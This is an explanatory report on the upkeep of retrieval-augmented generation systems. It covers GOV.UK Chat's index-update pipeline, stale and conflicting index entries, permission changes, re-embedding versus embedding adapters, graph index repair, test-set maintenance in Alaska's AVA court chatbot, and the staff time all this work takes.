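Operators who use retrieval don't have to retrain a model whenever a fact changes, but somebody has to maintain the documents, the index and the software that connects them. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, describe what went wrong in three systems they had built. Cognitive Reviewer lets PhD students at Deakin University in Australia upload research papers and ask questions about them. AI Tutor answered questions about one Deakin course from 38 documents, including videos, in a pilot with 200 students. The third was an experiment with 4,017 biomedical papers and 1,000 questions.

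The researchers sorted the failures into seven kinds. The examples in the table are invented and involve an assistant for a university course.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing content | No document gives the exam date, and the assistant makes one up. |
| Ranked too low | The timetable comes eleventh in the search, and only ten results go to the model. |
| Lost in prompt assembly | The search returns the timetable, but the software drops it to save space. |
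| Not extracted | The prompt contains this year's and last year's timetables, and the model gives the wrong date. |
| Wrong format | A student asks for a table and gets a paragraph. |
| Wrong level of detail | A student needs the hour of the exam and gets the month. |
| Incomplete | A student asks for the main points of three readings, and the answer covers two. |

Missing content, low ranking and careless prompt assembly all lower the hit rate, while the other four failures make answers worse after the search has succeeded. The list is useful for diagnosis because each failure needs a different remedy. However, the paper doesn't report how often each one occurred, so operators can't use it to decide what to fix first.

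Adding each chunk's file name and number to the prompt helped AI Tutor find the right information. The system was also more accurate with an input limit of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000.

Barnett and colleagues concluded that operators can validate a retrieval system only once it is running, because a new collection of documents rarely comes with test questions. That now seems a little too strong, since later operators have written their own test questions before launch, though they have also relied on trials with users.

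None of the seven failures involves a document that has changed. AI Tutor covered a single course and the biomedical collection was fixed, so the researchers had little chance to observe what happens when new information replaces old.

### One revised page

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions from the British government's published guidance, which changes every day. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the science and technology department published in October 2025, puts the index at about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 chunks. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* cites the website's frequent updates as the reason for preferring retrieval to fine-tuning.

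The team's engineering documentation, *govuk-chat*, describes what happens when a page changes. Suppose a page about a grant has seven sections, and an official edits one to raise the amount from £500 to £600. The publishing software puts a message containing the new page in a queue. A program picks up the message and locks the page's web address so that no other copy of the program can change the same entries at the same time. It then checks that the index doesn't already hold a newer version, because messages can arrive out of order.

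Next, the program checks that the page is in English, is of a supported type and has not been withdrawn. If the page fails any check, the program deletes whatever the index holds for that address. Otherwise, a parser extracts the text. Different types of page store their text in different places, so developers sometimes have to write a new parser before the assistant can use a new type.

The program then cuts the text into chunks at its headings and compares them with the chunks in the index. Six of the seven are unchanged, so it skips them. It computes an embedding for the remaining chunk, and the £600 version replaces the £500 one.

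Nobody has to do anything when this works. If the program meets an error its developers anticipated, it puts the message back in the queue and tries again later. If the error is unexpected, the program discards the message, because a developer will need to fix the code first. Until someone resends the message, the index keeps the old text, so the assistant will give the grant as £500 and link to a page that lists it as £600.

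### How two versions survive

A lost update leaves one outdated version in the index, while a lost deletion can leave two conflicting versions. Suppose the department publishes the new grant rules at a new address and removes the old page. The index depends on separate messages to add the new page and remove the old one, so if only the message to add arrives, both versions stay in the index.

A search index can become outdated without any software error. *Search synchronisation errors*, a 2025 guide to the GOV.UK website's ordinary search engine, warns that if someone deletes a document directly from a publishing database, no message goes to the queue, so the document stays in the search results until somebody removes it by hand. GOV.UK Chat has its own index but relies on the same kind of message to update it, so it could have the same problem.

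When a user asks how much the grant is, the search will probably return both the old and current versions, and the model may use the wrong one, as models sometimes did with Treasury statements in Seekr's test. If there is room for only one version, it may be the old one. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a reranking step that gives more weight to current content. This makes the current version more likely to come first but doesn't remove the old one.

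Even a very reliable queue lets errors accumulate. In an invented example where 300 pages change each day and the queue loses one message in a thousand, the system would miss about 110 page changes a year. Later edits to the same pages would correct some of these errors, but not missed deletions, because a deleted page is never edited again.

An operator therefore needs to compare the index with the source from time to time. According to *Fix out-of-date search indices*, another GOV.UK guide, the website's search index can become out of date after staff restore a backup or rebuild the index, and they then have to resend both the publish and the unpublish messages. GOV.UK Chat has a command that resends only the live pages, close to a million documents as of July 2024, so it would not remove a deleted page's old entry unless the operator started with an empty index.

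Some operators want to keep old versions of documents, for example to answer questions about which rules applied last March. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that records each document's versions and the changes between them. Indexing 34 technical documents took 186,000 tokens, or about 5,500 per document. At that rate and $2 per million tokens, indexing 100,000 documents would cost about $1,100, which a government could afford. The system's 10% error rate is a bigger problem, especially since many of the errors were in detecting changes, which is the reason to use the system.

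### Access rights and personal data

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises that searches filter out documents the user isn't allowed to read. This requires every chunk to carry the permissions of the document it came from.

Suppose a company restricts a policy document to managers without changing its text. Software that skips chunks with unchanged text might skip this update, and other employees would keep getting answers from a document they are no longer allowed to open. Operators should therefore test permission changes separately from text changes. Retrieval still has an advantage over fine-tuning here, since Barnett and colleagues point out that fine-tuning puts all the data into the model, where it is harder to control who sees what.

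GOV.UK Chat uses only public pages, so it avoids this problem, but public pages can contain personal data. DSIT reports that the team filters out document types likely to contain it, along with other unsuitable content, which reduces more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. If a page with personal data gets through, staff can add it to an exclusion list. *govuk-chat* has a separate command for deleting chunks already in the index, so someone who updates the list but forgets the command may leave the personal data searchable.

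### Retesting

A change that improves some answers can make others worse. The Government Digital Service therefore evaluates GOV.UK Chat through automated tests on questions with ideal answers, expert reviews of conversations, and monitoring of the live service. It judges each change by six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and whether the answer follows the retrieved guidance. The team doesn't patch answers to individual questions, because a fix has to work across the whole website.

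The test questions also need upkeep. When the grant rises from £500 to £600, a test that still expects £500 will fail an up-to-date system and pass an outdated one.

Human review takes so long that operators may cut it back. Alaska's state courts built a chatbot called AVA to help people with probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was planned to take three months but took more than 15 months. The team wrote 91 test questions, then cut the list to 16 because running and reviewing them all took too long. Court Leader’s Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, gives the reduced number as 15.

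The shorter test also gives much weaker evidence of accuracy. If a chatbot answers 16 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 91 correct answers, the limit is about 3%. Alaska's 16 questions were not random, since the team included complicated questions and some that AVA had previously got wrong. That makes them better at catching known errors, but a poor guide to how AVA handles questions the team didn't think of.

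AVA's maker could have made synchronisation easier by choosing a different kind of corpus. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* explains that the developers turned official information into a fixed set of questions and answers, whereas Beagle Plus, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, updates its content dynamically. A fixed set can't change by accident, but somebody has to notice when a court form changes and rewrite the answers that mention it.

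### Changing the embedding model

According to a decision record in *govuk-chat* (2025), GOV.UK Chat computed its embeddings with an OpenAI model in March 2025. By October, it had switched to Amazon's Titan. A switch like this normally means re-embedding the whole corpus, even if no document has changed, because each model converts meaning into numbers differently. Comparing a question embedded by one model with chunks embedded by another gives poor results.

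The burden of re-embedding depends on the size of the corpus. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports embedding 50 passages in 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics card. At that speed, 700,000 chunks would take 7 to 44 minutes, and 500 million would take four days to three weeks. GOV.UK's chunks may be longer than those passages, but re-embedding should still be a minor job for an organisation of that size. Retesting the search afterwards probably takes longer.

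Operators usually build a second index while the first continues to serve users, then switch over. Until the switch, they need storage for both indexes and have to update both whenever a page changes.

An adapter for embeddings avoids the wait by translating between the two models. (It is a different thing from the adapters that add knowledge to a language model.) Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, embedded 20,000 documents with both the old and the new model, then trained a function g to minimise the average of

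‖g(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

which is the squared distance between the translated embedding and the old one. The simplest version of g is a rotation, and the most accurate was a small neural network. When a question arrives, the new model embeds it, g translates the result, and the search runs on the old index.

On three text collections of a million items each, the adapters kept 95% to 99% of the recall that full re-embedding would have given, compared with 59% to 72% without an adapter. They added less than 10 microseconds per question. The adapters did worse when the two models had little in common. After a switch from GloVe, a much older type of embedding, the best adapter kept 71.5%.

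Zhao and colleagues object to this comparison. They argue that an adapter is worthwhile only if it beats the old model, which an operator who isn't ready to re-embed can keep using for both questions and documents. The table shows a typical upgrade on a million passages, from the small model MiniLM to the newer bge-base.

| Method | Relevant passages found in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Old model | 83.4% |
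| New model, after re-embedding everything | 88.1% |
| New model with the best adapter | about 56% |
| Old index picks 50 passages, new model re-ranks them | 87.8% |

The adapter kept 64% of the new model's recall, but it needed to keep 94.7% to match the old model. Zhao and colleagues tested five types of adapter on 15 pairs of models. Adapters beat the old model on only one pair, which consisted of two sizes of the same model, and by less than half a percentage point.

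The two papers also measured recall differently. Vejendla used documents as the questions and counted a result as correct if the new model would have returned it. Zhao and colleagues used search questions with passages already judged relevant, which is a closer test of what users need. For most operators, continuing to use the old model is a safer stopgap than adding an adapter.

The last row of the table shows a better way to postpone the work. For each question, the old index nominates 50 passages, and the new model embeds any it has not yet processed and ranks them all. Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on how much of the corpus this covers. With N passages, K nominations per question and m questions, the expected share that the new model has to embed is at most

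1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

For 50 nominations, a million passages and 6,980 questions, the limit is 29.5%. The measured share was 25% to 27%, because some passages came up for many questions. Users have to wait while the new model embeds passages. The operator also still has to embed the rest of the corpus before retiring the old index, so the method delays the work without reducing it.

### Insertions and deletions

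An index can deteriorate even if the embedding model stays the same. Many approximate search methods store the embeddings as a graph that links each one to others nearby. A search starts somewhere in the graph and follows links towards the question's embedding. Deleting an embedding can cut a route that searches relied on. *Onyx* (2026) explains that deletions are harder than insertions because the software has to update every embedding that links to the deleted one, and there may be many.

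*FreshDiskANN* (2021) showed that two popular graph indexes, HNSW and NSG, became less accurate over a long series of insertions and deletions when updated with simple rules. It proposes keeping the main index on disk and collecting recent changes in a small index in memory. A background process periodically merges the two and repairs the links. In an index of a billion items, merging insertions equal to 5% of the index and the same number of deletions took about a tenth as long as rebuilding it. The system answered 1,000 searches a second and found at least 95% of the true nearest neighbours.

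Merging in batches spreads the repair work over many deletions, but a deleted chunk can stay in the main index until the next merge. The software has to filter it out of the results until then, or a withdrawn policy will remain searchable.

An operator with 700,000 chunks has the easier option of rebuilding the graph from the stored embeddings whenever it deteriorates, without embedding anything again. Noticing the problem may be harder, because a deteriorating index stops finding some of the pages it used to find but produces no error message. The operator can check for this by running a sample of questions against every embedding in the index and comparing the results with those of the normal search. *RAGOps* (2025) recommends monitoring whether retrieved documents remain relevant as the sources and embeddings change, and argues that data maintenance needs a process separate from software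 releases.

### Upkeep without an index

Free generation avoids all of this work because it has no queue, parser or index, and therefore no outdated chunks. But the operator still needs test questions and has to rerun them whenever the model changes. Tom Martin, whose company developed AVA, told NBC News that he expects regular checks, and perhaps new prompts, as companies release some models and retire others. A system that answers without documents would need much the same work.

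The two designs differ more when an answer is wrong. With retrieval, the operator can trace which step failed, and if the document was wrong, correcting it can fix every answer that depends on it. With free generation, there is no document to correct, so the operator can fine-tune the model, wait for a better one or add the right answer to the standing instructions. After enough additions, those instructions become a small corpus that someone has to keep up to date.

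A retrieval system's wrong answers may not come from its documents. When the team asked the chatbot AVA where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. The developers had told AVA to use only the information they supplied, yet they had trouble with hallucinations whichever model they used. The error most likely came from the model's weights, so correcting the documents would not have removed it.

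### Staff time

Evidence on how much staff time this work takes is very thin, because none of these reports gives staff hours. Stacey Marz, who runs the administration of Alaska's courts, called AVA "so very labor-intensive", but the 15 months were mostly spent building the chatbot, and that figure doesn't show how many people worked on it or for how long. According to the GOV.UK decision record, the code that splits pages into chunks needs maintenance and the search servers take up developers' time, but the record gives no figures. The team considered using a Google search service instead, which would have cost substantially less at low usage but offered too little control over the chunks and would have needed a lot of new code.

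*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), an interview study, reports no established best practice for maintaining these systems. It recommends testing after every change, which suggests the work grows with the number of changes as well as the size of the corpus. A handbook that changes twice a year might need very little attention, while a website that changes every day could need a permanent team.

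None of these operators also ran the same service without retrieval, so their reports can't show how much work retrieval adds. The earlier cost example assumed $2,000 a month for upkeep, which after server bills would pay for about 25 hours of work at $75 an hour. These reports don't show whether that is more than enough or far too little.
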